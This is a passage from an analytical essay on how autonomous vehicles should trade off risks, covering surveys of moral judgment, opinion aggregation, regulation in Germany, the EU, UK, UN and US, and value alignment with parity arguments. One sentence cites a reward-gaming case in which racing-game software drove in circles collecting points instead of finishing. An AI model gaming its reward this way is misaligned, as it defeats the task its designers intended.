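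Some of this variation is probably imprecision. In the follow-up, 51 people used the slider to show where a crash was least likely, a question with a correct answer. Their average was almost exactly in the middle, but the standard error of 1.75 implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.75 × √51, or 12.5 steps. If the moral answers contained the same amount of error, real disagreement would have a standard deviation of √(18.7² − 12.5²), or about 14 steps, which is still more than the effect of the passengers.

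The imprecision also makes it hard to tell from the slider positions which people have rejected the goal of minimising crashes. Someone who leaves the AV eight steps from the middle may have a moral reason, or may have aimed for the middle and missed.

The average and standard deviation can't show whether people fall into opposing camps. Suppose 60% of respondents want step 50, the exact middle, and 40% want step 75. The average is 60, and with the same imprecision as in the follow-up, the standard deviation is about 17.5. A population with a smooth range of opinions centred on 60 could have the same average and standard deviation. A setting of 60 would be a reasonable compromise for that population, but almost nobody in the divided one would want it. Krügel and Uhl could show whether German respondents are divided this way by publishing a histogram.

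The German answers depended partly on which side the fuller car was on, which has no obvious moral basis. In the 2022 version, people moved an empty AV about 3.6 steps less when the fuller car was on the right, a larger effect than that of an extra passenger. With one person on the left and five on the right, the average position was statistically indistinguishable from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suspect a driving habit, because German drivers must form a corridor for emergency vehicles between the far left lane and the other lanes. A developer who copied the average answers would give five people less protection when they were on the right than when they were on the left.

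### Text and video

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked people to judge human drivers in everyday situations. In one story, a mother driving her child to school comes to a yellow light. She is either caring or abusive, and she either stops or speeds up to beat the red light. The child then arrives on time, or a minor crash makes the child miss school. In the other story, a man is taking a cat to the vet. The researchers independently varied the driver's character, whether the driver followed the rules, and the outcome, so each story had eight versions.

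The first study used answers from 457 professional ethicists, recruited from scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. Each rated one version of each story, scoring how acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10. About half read the stories and the rest watched them as computer-animated videos. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating.

| Feature | Text | Video | Combined |
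|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver instead of a bad one | +1.06 | +3.72 | +2.39 |
| Keeping the traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.14 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +1.05 |

Character had the largest effect overall, but only because it mattered so much in the videos. Among the ethicists who read the stories, the outcome mattered most and character least, but the outcome made no detectable difference among those who watched them.

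The result for traffic rules is the strangest. Ethicists who read the scenarios approved of drivers less when they kept the rule, while those who watched videos approved of them more. The two effects almost cancel out, so the combined figure gives the false impression that ethicists don't care about traffic rules. A regulator deciding how AVs should treat yellow lights could cite the text results to support a permissive rule or the video results to support a strict one.

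Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. In an earlier study with the same texts and a similar sample, keeping the rule had raised approval. Readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the driver, or seen the offence as merely a breach of convention. The videos opened with striking scenes of cruelty to a child or a stray dog, which may have distracted viewers from the crash.

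In the second study, 146 students watched 15 scenes on a 360-degree screen, including a cow crossing the road and an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. A good character raised the students' personal approval by 3.27 points, following the rule raised it by 0.88, and avoiding a collision raised it by 0.73. On average, the students gave higher ratings when asked what was acceptable to them personally (5.69) than what was acceptable for society (5.18). A regulator would have to choose which question to ask.

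It is unclear how the effect of character applies to AVs, since they can't show bad character by mistreating children or dogs. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that an AV could show good character by braking gently or being courteous at junctions, but they want to test this before recommending it. The finding could also mean that people excuse a manoeuvre when they like the driver. If so, people might approve more of the same close pass when the car's company has a friendly image, though the cyclist would be in just as much danger.

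People's responses depend on the available answers as well as the format. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, discusses a study of crash dilemmas by Bigman and Gray. When people had to choose a side, 79.7% preferred to save those of higher social status. Only 12.7% did so when they could also choose to treat both sides equally.

In a 2025 book on self-driving cars, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair say that the preference for saving more lives survived this change, with 81.6% still in favour and 17.9% choosing equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks the book swapped these figures. If so, the equality option greatly weakened that preference too.

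Krügel and Uhl's slider lets people leave the AV in the middle, so they don't have to favor either vehicle. But someone who chooses the middle may want to treat both vehicles equally or to have as few crashes as possible, and the position alone doesn't show which.

### Whether the ethicists agree

The ethicists also answered 11 questions about what matters to them in moral situations. Cecchini and colleagues used the answers to classify nearly all the ethicists as virtue ethicists (who emphasise character), deontologists (rules) or consequentialists (outcomes). They tested for differences between the groups, such as deontologists reacting more strongly than the others to a broken traffic rule, and found no significant ones. They infer that ethicists tend to agree about low-stakes traffic cases whatever their theory, which would make it feasible to base an AV's decisions on shared judgments.

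However, the test compared the average reactions of three groups, and these can match even when individuals disagree. If half of each group gives a scene 2 points and the other half gives it 8, every group averages 5. A person's theory then makes no difference to the rating, but the ethicists still disagree sharply.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much individuals differed. Ratings of good and bad drivers differed by 2.39 points, or 1.21 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 2 points. Two ethicists judging similar scenes would then differ by about 2.2 points on average, nearly as much as the ratings of good and bad drivers did.

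The groups may also have been too similar for the test to detect much difference between them. An ethicist went into a group if their score for that theory was at least 0.3 standard deviations above their next-highest score. Someone who cared almost equally about character, rules and outcomes could therefore end up in any of the three groups.

The students' results are better evidence that a person's theory makes little difference. A statistical comparison favoured, by about 63 to 1, the model in which the groups reacted alike. But this comparison doesn't measure agreement between individuals either. A direct test would be to show everyone the same scenes and measure how often two people reach the same verdict.

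Interviews with experts make disagreement easier to see. In *All things equal*, a study of AV experts' views on trolley problems, some experts leaned towards saving the most lives, while others thought an AV should obey the rules of the road even if more people died. One said that pedestrians should be free to cross anywhere without forfeiting their lives, and others vehemently disagreed. Crashes may divide people more than yellow lights do, but specialists also disagreed about the ordinary manoeuvre involving the cyclist and the double line.

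### From many answers to one setting

Even a perfect survey would leave the developer with many answers and one car to program. Suppose nine people say how many centimetres an AV should move from the middle towards the car with fewer people in it:

0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 15, 20, 20, 30

| Method | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 0 cm | Four people chose it, more than any other answer |
| Median | 5 cm | Four people want less and four want more |
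| Average | 10 cm | The answers add up to 90 |

Each method is a reasonable way to respect the same nine opinions, though none of the nine people chose the average. If people prefer settings closer to their own answer, the median, 5 cm, wins a vote against any alternative. For example, five of the nine prefer it to 0 cm, and five prefer it to 10 cm.

The average is also easier to manipulate. If the person who wants 30 cm says 75 cm instead, the average rises from 10 cm to 15 cm, while the median stays at 5 cm. But the median gives mild and strong opinions equal weight, as the votes on driving clips did.

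Averaging people's answers works badly when two good options lie on either side of a bad one. If half of the respondents would pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the branch.

The developer must also decide whether to average people's preferred lane positions or the weights they give to harm on each side. Under the formula for lane position, someone who gives both sides equal weight wants no shift, while someone who gives one side 20 times as much weight wants a shift of 30 cm. Averaging these positions gives a shift of 15 cm. Averaging the weights gives 10.5, for which the formula produces a shift of 24 cm.

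Geisslinger is not the only researcher to estimate weights from surveys. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete choice modelling, which infers how much people value each feature from the options they pick. A single set of weights makes a planner easy to program, but it can hide disagreement among the people surveyed.

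### The case for and against using public opinion

The main argument for asking the public is that they bear the risks. Krügel argues that road users should have a say in how cars distribute risk among them. If nobody asks them, engineers and companies will choose for them, perhaps without noticing that the choice is a moral one.

Krügel and Uhl also argue that drivers under the pressure of a real situation follow their own interests, whatever they think is right. A survey asks people beforehand, when they can think about how cars should behave in general. An AV can then drive according to their answers, even when those conflict with their interests at the time. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgments of the people it affects, collected in a popular vote.

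They connect this to contract theories of ethics, which hold that imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have agreed to it. Software trained on a representative sample could count as an "aggregate consensus". But the four people who wanted no shift did not agree to a 10 cm shift just because their answers went into the average. A fair procedure may make the result legitimate and give them a duty to accept it, but it doesn't mean they consented to the risk.

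A popular vote would also differ from the survey in who takes part. Of the 4,104 people who began the German survey, only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly, and Krügel and Uhl excluded the rest. This was sensible in an experiment, but excluding more than half of the voters from a public vote would not be very democratic, and including them would mean counting many answers from people who had misunderstood the question. Explaining the risks to a smaller, randomly chosen panel might work better.

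Krügel's dissertation summarises several objections to relying on people's moral intuitions. Nyholm objects that surveys collect preferences, whereas ethics requires arguments for and against each option. Others point out that preferences can be racist or otherwise unacceptable. Most respondents also have little experience with AVs, so their opinions are likely to change.

Respondents' lack of experience with autonomous cars is becoming less of a problem. Krügel and Uhl collected responses in December 2021, and researchers can now question people who encounter robotaxis every day. But people learn more about comfort and courtesy from daily experience than they do about rare dangers.

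Public opinion is therefore better evidence on some questions than on others. Cyclists know how frightening a pass at 1.5 m feels, and residents know how much traffic noise bothers them. But neither group has special knowledge of how often a child steps out from behind a van, and people can't find that out by voting.

The most basic objection, from Keeling, is that a society could agree on an immoral rule. Hölzer describes a method, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, that tries to allow for this. It first filters out preferences that seem to result from bias or a badly designed question. Support for a policy then depends on how well the policy fits both the remaining preferences and the leading moral theories. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

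They use age as an example. In the Moral Machine, people strongly favoured saving the young, but 61.1% of Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred to treat all ages equally when given that option. Moral theories also conflict, since a utilitarian may count the extra years a young person has left, while a Kantian rejects any distinction based on personal features. Their solution is to follow the right to equal treatment, which rules out taking age into account.

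Hölzer finds the approach promising but says it doesn't specify how to balance public preferences against moral theories. He adds that human rights may rule out some options without identifying a single correct one. This matters especially in everyday driving, where the remaining options often differ only in degree. Human rights don't determine whether a car should shift by 5 cm or 10 cm, so a regulator using this method would still have to choose between the median and the average.

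## Who should set the trade-offs

A regulator choosing between a 5 cm and a 10 cm shift in lane position needs the authority to decide as well as a method. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, argues that even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, a private company might still have no authority to regulate it. Similarly, a company that found the best lane position could lack the authority to set it. The candidates for that authority are the manufacturer, the passenger, experts and public authorities.

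### The manufacturer or the passenger

Manufacturers make most of these choices now. They know what their software can do, and they can change a setting across a whole fleet with one update. They may also have to pay when a choice goes wrong, which is some reason to let them make it. Koopman and Widen (2024), an engineer and a law professor, want the law to hold the manufacturer responsible when its software drives negligently (*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*).

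However, a company pays only when someone can prove what caused the harm. In the lane example, a planner that moves 14 cm away from the truck doubles the risk to the small car's driver, but after a crash that driver could hardly prove the 14 cm made the difference. The company also sells its product to the passenger, not to the people outside. A Mercedes representative once said the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety first in a crash. Germany responded with a 2022 decree, part of which became known as the "Mercedes rule". Under this rule, an AV that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people must not put the occupants' protection above those people's.

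Himmelreich suggests letting passengers set at least some of the driving parameters. He argues that people have good reasons to disagree about how to balance safety against speed, and that they may sometimes put their own interests first. An adjustable ethical setting could be a dial that runs from protecting the passenger to protecting everyone else.

The lane example shows how letting people choose their own settings might leave everyone worse off. Suppose everyone rides in an AV, and each person is beside the truck as often as they are in the small car on the other side. If all the AVs stay at the midpoint, each person's expected harm over the two positions is 2.50 + 1.00 = 3.50. Someone who alone turns the dial to "protect me" lowers their own total to 2.00 + 1.00 = 3.00. If everyone does this, each person's total rises to 2.00 + 2.00 = 4.00.

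Each person gains by choosing the selfish setting, whatever the others do, but when everyone chooses it, they all end up 14% worse off than if nobody had. A common limit on how selfish the setting can be would solve this prisoner's dilemma, while giving each passenger more freedom would not.

A passenger has a stronger claim to choose settings that barely affect other people, such as how gently the car pulls away on an empty road. Tesla's speed settings affect people outside the car much more, so they need a limit that the passenger does not choose.

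### Experts or public authorities

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which reported in 2017, shows both the value and the limits of expert judgment. Its members included lawyers and philosophers, and a former constitutional judge chaired it. They agreed that an AV must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. They had more trouble deciding whether the number of victims should matter. Their ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

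The commission's members could not agree on a consistent explanation for this. One argument in their report is that nobody knows in advance who will be hurt, so everyone has an interest in programming that minimises the number of victims, as long as it lowers the risk to every road user equally. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

Himmelreich says it is an open question which moral theory is correct. Even if experts had the correct theory, he argues, they would not be entitled to impose its answers on everyone, because people should have some freedom to act on their own beliefs and make mistakes.

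Experts have a better claim to decide how developers should look for danger. Koopman and Widen want AV companies to follow the industry's own consensus safety standards, which they say grew out of past accidents. These standards require a company to identify hazards, analyse the risks and reduce them. A team that follows them should notice the parked van and record how it decided to respond, but the standards don't specify how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

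Public authorities can bind every manufacturer at once, which removes the commercial pressure to favour passengers. In a democracy, voters can replace the people in charge. European governments also have a duty to act, because the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights obliges them to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers, including those on the roads.

The main objection is that governments may not understand what they are regulating. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that the necessary skills are concentrated in private companies. Governments are also slow. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft United Nations rules took roughly ten years to finalise. A developer may replace its planner several times in that period.

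People also disagree about which level of government should decide. In a 2024 survey cited by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), 52% of US adults wanted their local government to keep control over whether and how AVs could use local roads, and 21% did not. Local rules would make sense for kerbs and quiet streets, but it would be odd for a car to change its position beside a truck at every city boundary.

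### What Himmelreich's argument leaves open

Himmelreich's main example is the unprotected left turn, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic. Each turn carries a negligible risk, but across a fleet these risks add up to a significant number of injuries, as they do at blocked crosswalks. The company could instead send its cars around the block, which is safer but slower.

Himmelreich considers two common ways of setting the trade-offs and rejects both. One is to deduce them from a moral theory. The other is to ask people or observe them, which shows how much they disagree but not how to resolve the disagreement. Majority support may not justify forcing everyone to comply, and he says majority opinion can't settle whether it does.

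Himmelreich concludes that these are collective decisions, which belong to political philosophy. A good decision has to respect reasonable pluralism (people often disagree for good reasons), leave individuals some control over their own lives, and come from a body with legitimate authority. When a company's decision affects basic goods such as liberty, safety or opportunity, the company should therefore make that decision more democratic. He mentions government regulation, stakeholder participation and public deliberation as possible ways to do this.

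This is a convincing argument against leaving fleet policy to a product team. But the three procedures could produce different left-turn policies, and he doesn't choose between them. His concerns can also conflict. For example, a dial gives passengers more control over their lives by taking some away from cyclists. And since almost every driving parameter affects safety a little, his principle needs a threshold, or the public would have to deliberate about details such as how hard the car brakes for a bird. He leaves the details of policy to cooperation between disciplines.

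Passing distances are a partial model for dividing these decisions. A legislature sets a minimum, the company decides how much more room to leave, and the passenger has no say in either. For left turns, a regulator could similarly set the smallest gap in traffic that an AV may use, and let passengers who dislike such turns ask for a longer route.

### Would official rules decide the truck and small car case?

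Official texts in Europe and the United States contain many principles relevant to an AV driving between a truck and a small car, but none specifies where in the lane it should drive.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Most relevant requirement | Truck and small car |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Advice | Less harm than human drivers cause | Undecided |
| German act of 2021 and decree of 2022 | In force | No lower priority for people outside the AV | Undecided |
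| European expert group, 2020 | Advice | No group worse off, and existing inequalities reduced | Leans towards protecting the small car |
| EU type-approval rules, 2022 | In force | Appropriate distances from other road users | Undecided |
| UK statement of safety principles | Draft | Driving like a careful and competent human | Undecided |
| UN rules, 2026 | Adopted, expected in force in January 2027 | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful human's | Left largely to the manufacturer |
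| US federal law | In force | No unreasonable risk | Undecided |
| California's permit system | In force | Conditions on the operator | Undecided, but a condition could settle it |

The German act requires an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm, puts human life above other interests and does not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain similar provisions and also forbid ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside.

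Under the lane formula, this last provision would still allow a range of positions. Suppose a planner multiplies the occupant's harm by a weight w and counts everyone else's at full value. If people outside the AV must not rank lower than the occupant, w can be anything from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, a weight of 0 puts the AV 23 cm towards the truck and a weight of 1 puts it 3 cm towards the small car, so every position in that 26 cm range would be legal. The provision would forbid counting the occupant double, which moves the AV 7 cm towards the car. However, the provision appears among the requirements for emergencies, so a company could argue that it does not apply to ordinary lane position.

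The EU rules are less vague about cyclists and pedestrians, since they require an AV to anticipate vulnerable road users, even those hidden from view. But ETSC, a European road safety group, objected that the tests in the draft focused on other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover vulnerable road users in cities. Companies have less reason to take a requirement seriously if nobody tests whether they meet it.

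The European Commission's expert group comes closest to a verdict. Its fifth recommendation, as Koopman and Widen summarise it, is that AVs should adapt their behaviour to redress existing inequalities in risk. People in small cars are more vulnerable than truck drivers, so this suggests giving the small car more room. It can't mean protecting others regardless of the risk to the occupant, because the 23 cm shift more than doubles the occupant's expected harm. The sixth recommendation is to deal with dilemmas in advance through shared principles for distributing risk, but someone must still turn those principles into numbers before a planner can use them.

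Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and roads safer overall. The government published ten draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The sixth would have an AV minimise risk to its occupants and other road users and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and depending on the outcome, the statement of principles will go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

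A careful and competent driver might edge away from the truck or stay in the centre, so the standard doesn't determine which an AV should do. People in the government's workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. The draft is clearer about other judgment calls. Under it, AVs should obey road markings, so an AV would have to stay behind a cyclist who rode too fast for the exception to the double-line rule. The draft also says that a developer comparing its AV with human drivers should use drivers who follow traffic rules, so the developer could not defend illegal passes by showing that many people make them.

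The UN rules use almost the same standard. Countries adopted them on 24 June 2026 in two versions, under agreements with different members. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. Under the older agreement, from 1958, a vehicle that one member country has approved can go on sale in the others without further checks. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explains that approval depends on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

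The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave manufacturers a good deal of freedom. They would have to explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, but they could compare the AV with a model of a human driver, assess its behaviour or combine the two, with no approach presumed better. One company might therefore justify moving away from trucks and another staying in the centre of the lane, and both could win approval.

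The UN rules also require AVs to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would still let an AV slow for traffic lights or wait at an unprotected turn, even if others had to adjust their speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Slowing for a parked van is a similar case, but someone still has to decide when caution becomes unreasonable. The rules don't cover the choice of route, because the driving task they regulate excludes route planning (AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*).

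In the United States, a company does not need federal approval before putting an AV on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act later if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. A lane position that slightly raises the risk to small cars would be almost impossible to detect this way. The country is not a party to the 1958 agreement, but it belongs to the 1998 agreement. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), its members are expected to start bringing a new rule into national law or explain in writing why they cannot.

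California has more direct control because AV operators need a state permit, and the state can restrict where they drive, as it did with the freeway ban. Permit conditions could also specify lane positions or passing distances, but the state imposed the ban in response to plain errors, so it is weak evidence of how the state would handle a judgment call.

### Why a lower crash average may not be enough

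Most of these texts compare AVs with human drivers, and Koopman and Widen argue that a favourable comparison is necessary but not sufficient. They would also require AV companies to limit how much risk they shift onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, follow industry safety standards, satisfy regulators on specific risks, and address ethics and equity.

They also argue that averages can mislead. A new AV on empty city streets in good weather will look safe compared with the average human, who drives a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives in snow. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A company might also add automatic emergency braking together with software that drives worse than a human. If the braking prevents more crashes than the software causes, total crashes fall, and the company can present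 the whole improvement as a benefit of automation.

Waymo's record has made some of these doubts less pressing since 2024, but it still covers too few miles for a precise comparison of deaths. Koopman and Widen put the human death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Their other objection would apply even if the average were accurate. They imagine that AVs halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall's example of an AV that saves 1,000 car occupants and kills 100 more pedestrians. The net saving is 900 lives, but some of the risk has moved from occupants to pedestrians. They add that in ordinary law, saving 1,000 lives does not excuse someone for a homicide.

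The usual reply is that extra conditions lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of deploying AVs once they are 10% safer than human drivers. In its consultation, the British government rejects a standard above "careful and competent" partly because further requirements would probably slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits.

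Whether this reply works depends on how long the extra condition delays the rollout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AVs would prevent 500 deaths a year, and that the condition would prevent a further 20 pedestrian deaths a year for ten years, or 200 in total. Delaying the whole rollout by a year would mean 500 deaths that AVs could have prevented, while a month's delay would mean about 42. The break-even delay is just under five months. Koopman and Widen reject this calculation's assumption that all deaths are interchangeable, so they could reasonably accept a somewhat longer delay.

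How long a condition delays a launch depends on what it requires. A company can leave cyclists another 20 cm without postponing the launch. Proving from crash records that no group is worse off would take a long time, especially for small groups such as wheelchair users, who appear in few crashes. A regulator can avoid most of that delay by testing how the AV behaves around wheelchair users before launch and collecting crash data afterwards.

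A ban on making any group worse off than it is with human drivers also gives limited protection, because an AV can be much safer than a human driver and still favour its own occupant. Suppose an AV is one-fifth as likely as a human driver to hit a neighbouring vehicle from the same position. In the lane example, the small-car driver's expected harm is 1.00 beside a human driver in the centre, 0.20 beside a centred AV, and 0.40 beside an AV positioned only to protect its own occupant. The ban would allow the last of these, although it doubles the harm compared with the centred AV. To prevent that, the rule would have to compare the AV's setting with others the company could have chosen, as well as with human drivers.

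### Disclosure and liability

An outsider can make that comparison only if the company reveals what its settings do. Companies publish more about results than about trade-offs. Besides Waymo's pedestrian record, the British consultation cites 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, both with cyclists and with motorcyclists. Separate figures for each group help detect the risk transfers that worry Koopman and Widen, but they do not show what the car gives up to protect a cyclist or how much more protection it could have given. Ford tells owners that BlueCruise can move "subtly" away from large vehicles, but that description does not include a distance.

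Official rules don't fill the gap. The British government left explainability out of its draft principles because it thinks other parts of the system can deal with it better. A safety case contains much more detail, but it is mainly for the authorities. Consumer Reports warns that in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become a company's unreviewed statement about itself. It wants independent assessment, and crash reports that include miles driven.

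EU rules require an AV to record certain events, including when it intentionally starts to cross a lane line. But it only has to store that record if an event such as an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or an abandoned lane change follows within 30 seconds. An AV that crosses a double line to pass a cyclist and returns safely doesn't have to keep a record of the decision. The list of events to record doesn't include shifts within a lane.

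China's 2025 ethical guidelines go further on paper. According to China Daily, they call for the algorithms and models behind automated driving to be clearly documented and accessible, to guarantee the public's right to know. A short statement of how the car behaves would be more useful to most people than a neural network's parameters.

Companies have a legal reason to hesitate. The liability dilemma that Lin's New America essay described for routes also applies to lane position. If a company writes down that its cars move away from trucks, an injured small-car driver can use the document to show that the company knowingly shifted risk onto people like them. If the company never considers the question, the driver's lawyer can ask why it ignored an obvious danger. Other companies probably learned from the Mercedes episode to say less, since a frank statement led to a new rule.

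Lin nevertheless recommends openness. He argues that if outsiders can't see how a company weighed the risks, it is unclear whether the company took proper care. He expects secrecy to protect a developer only for a while. He also compares these choices to making public policy without realising it. A written record could hurt the company in court, but it could also show that the company considered alternatives and had a reason for its choice. That defence would not help a company that favoured passengers simply because they were paying customers.

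Regulators could make it less risky for operators to disclose how their cars drive. They could ask each operator to publish a few measurable behaviours, such as its cars' usual passing distance for cyclists, approach speed at a blocked crosswalk and largest shift away from a truck, then approve a range for each behaviour. An operator that stayed within the range would have some protection against claims that the setting was unlawful, but would remain liable if its cars failed to follow it. The operator could keep its code secret, and cyclists with distance sensors could check the published passing distance.

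## How far value alignment can settle these cases

An operator that has to keep its cars' passing distance within an approved range must still choose a specific distance. Better value alignment may not settle that choice, because even an AV that matched human values perfectly could face choices that those values do not decide.

One case can test that claim. On a school-day morning, an AV can take a passenger to work in 12 minutes along a street with a primary school, or in 15 minutes along the main road. Both routes are legal, and the AV drives carefully on either. Children are crossing the school street, and each passing car adds a little danger, noise and worry. This is a judgment call by the definition in Lin's essay for New America, because people can defend either route. The definition doesn't explain why neither route is plainly right, and the remedy depends on the reason.

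### What the AV could be aligned with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates the technical problem of encoding values in a machine from the normative problem of choosing which values to encode. He lists six possible targets for alignment.

| Target | The AV does what... | Result for the two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the passenger tells it to do | "Take me to work" fits both |
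| Expressed intentions | the passenger means | Open, unless the passenger has thought about the route |
| Revealed preferences | the passenger's behaviour shows they prefer | Depends on how the software explains past trips |
| Informed preferences | the passenger would want if rational and informed | Excludes choices based on a mistake about the risk |
| Interests | is objectively good for the passenger | Probably the school street, but leaves out the children |
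| Values | it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | Depends on the principle |

Taken literally, the instruction "take the fastest route" would settle the matter, but a passenger who gives it is probably not thinking about the school. Gabriel warns against such literalism with the example of software trained to maximise its score in a racing game. The software drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

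Understanding what the passenger means would avoid such mistakes, but the passenger may not have formed an intention that covers the case. Gabriel notes that the philosopher Michael Bratman sees intentions as belonging to partial plans, whose details people fill in later. Someone who intends to be at work by nine may have no intention about the school street.

Past behaviour is a poor substitute. Suppose the passenger used to drive to work and took the school street on 60 mornings out of 100. They may slightly prefer it, have been late on those mornings, or not care which street they take. The record fits all three explanations, but each has different implications for today. Gabriel adds that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Parents who gave up years ago on letting their children walk to school may no longer show any preference for a quiet street.

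Correcting the passenger's factual mistakes helps, but a rational and well-informed passenger can still be selfish. Considering the passenger's interests has a similar drawback because it provides no way to weigh them against those of other people.

Gabriel therefore favours values, since a moral principle can let the passenger decide some things while protecting other people from the results. But he offers several possible principles. One is to give priority to the worst-off, which favours the main road unless, say, the passenger will lose a badly paid job by arriving late. Another is to do what a compassionate and wise agent would do, which might mean taking either road. All of them rule out speeding past the school gate, but they don't all lead to the same route.

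### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the passenger, the parents and the developer agree on the facts and on what matters, and still find neither route better. Parity would explain this. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, defends parity with what she calls the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two routes, it runs as follows:

1. The school street is neither better nor worse than the main road.
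2. A school street that takes 11 minutes, with nothing else changed, is better than one that takes 12.
3. The 11-minute school street is still not better than the main road.
4. The 12-minute school street and the main road are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would also be better than the other.
5. So the 12-minute school street is not better than the main road, not worse and not equally good.

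The saved minute has to come from something harmless, such as a retimed traffic light far from the school. If the AV saved it by driving faster past the school gate, step 2 would be doubtful. Every step must also compare the routes in the same respect, which here is their overall merit for everyone they affect.

A cost function can't reproduce these judgments, because if it scores the two routes as equal, saving a minute on the school street tips the choice to that street. Chang told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that, of any two values, one must be better or the two must be equal. She holds that values can also be on a par, even if lengths and weights can't.

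Step 1 may not be true of these routes. At the federal values used for the crosswalk, three minutes are worth $1.09, which outweighs an added chance of death of up to 80 in a billion. That is the risk of more than six miles of average American driving, and a few hundred metres past a school probably add much less. Someone who counts only time and deaths at these values should therefore judge the school street better. The argument depends on there being other reasons to find neither route better, and there are good ones, such as the parents' worry, the children's freedom to walk alone, or the fact that the children bear the danger and save no time.

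The argument also doesn't show that the routes are comparable. For that, *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) uses a second argument, the chaining argument. If the school street became slower, a minute at a time, until the trip took an hour, it would clearly be worse than the main road, so the two would be comparable. The minutes could then be taken off again, one at a time. It is hard to believe that removing a single minute could ever make two comparable routes incomparable, so they should still be comparable when the trip is back to 12 minutes.

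Chang limits this argument to cases where people can trade one consideration off against another. Some economists have held that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so a change is an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Suppose the passenger and a child have well-being of 10 and 9 if the AV takes the school street, and 9 and 10 if it takes the main road. Under the economists' rule, these outcomes are incomparable. But if a slightly quicker main road raised the passenger's 9 to 10, the main road would be better, so a small change can make incomparable outcomes comparable. Anyone who thinks that a stranger's minutes can't be weighed against a child's safety can therefore reject the chaining argument, although governments do weigh such things when they price time and safety.

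### Ignorance and vagueness

Some philosophers accept that these choices are puzzling but explain them without parity. One explanation is that either one route is better or the routes are equally good, but nobody can tell which is true.

Chang's reply begins with a choice between tea and coffee. Someone who tastes both is the authority on which tastes better to them. If neither does, and a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee, there is no hidden fact for them to discover. Nobody has that authority over how a child's danger compares with a commuter's time. For such cases Chang relies on practical certainty, which means being confident enough to act, given what is at stake. A person can go to work fairly sure they turned off the kitchen light, but they would need to be much surer that they hadn't left a baby in a hot car. Chang accepts that high stakes make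 practical certainty harder to reach. Ignorance is therefore a more plausible explanation for why the school street case is hard than for why the choice between tea and coffee is, especially since developers rarely know the exact risk on either route.

Another explanation is that "better" is vague, as "heap" is. Suppose people can reasonably value the burden on the school at anywhere from 1 to 6 minutes of the passenger's time. Saving either 3 or 4 minutes is then enough on some of these valuations but not on others. The school street is better on all of them only if it saves more than 6 minutes. This model reproduces the premises of the small-improvement argument without a fourth relation.

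Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable with". The argument resembles the old paradox in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. Elson says Chang's defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine her argument.

The dispute affects whether software may choose at random. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that a machine may flip a coin when the problem is uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but not when the options are on a par. She wants machines to recognise hard choices and involve a person in them. She leads a publicly funded project on this idea, described in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

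Chang also argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of value cannot represent parity, so she would probably reject the 1-to-6-minute model as an account of parity. An engineer could still use the model because it shows when reasonable valuations do not settle a choice, and the software needs that information whichever explanation is correct.

### Uncertainty about moral theories

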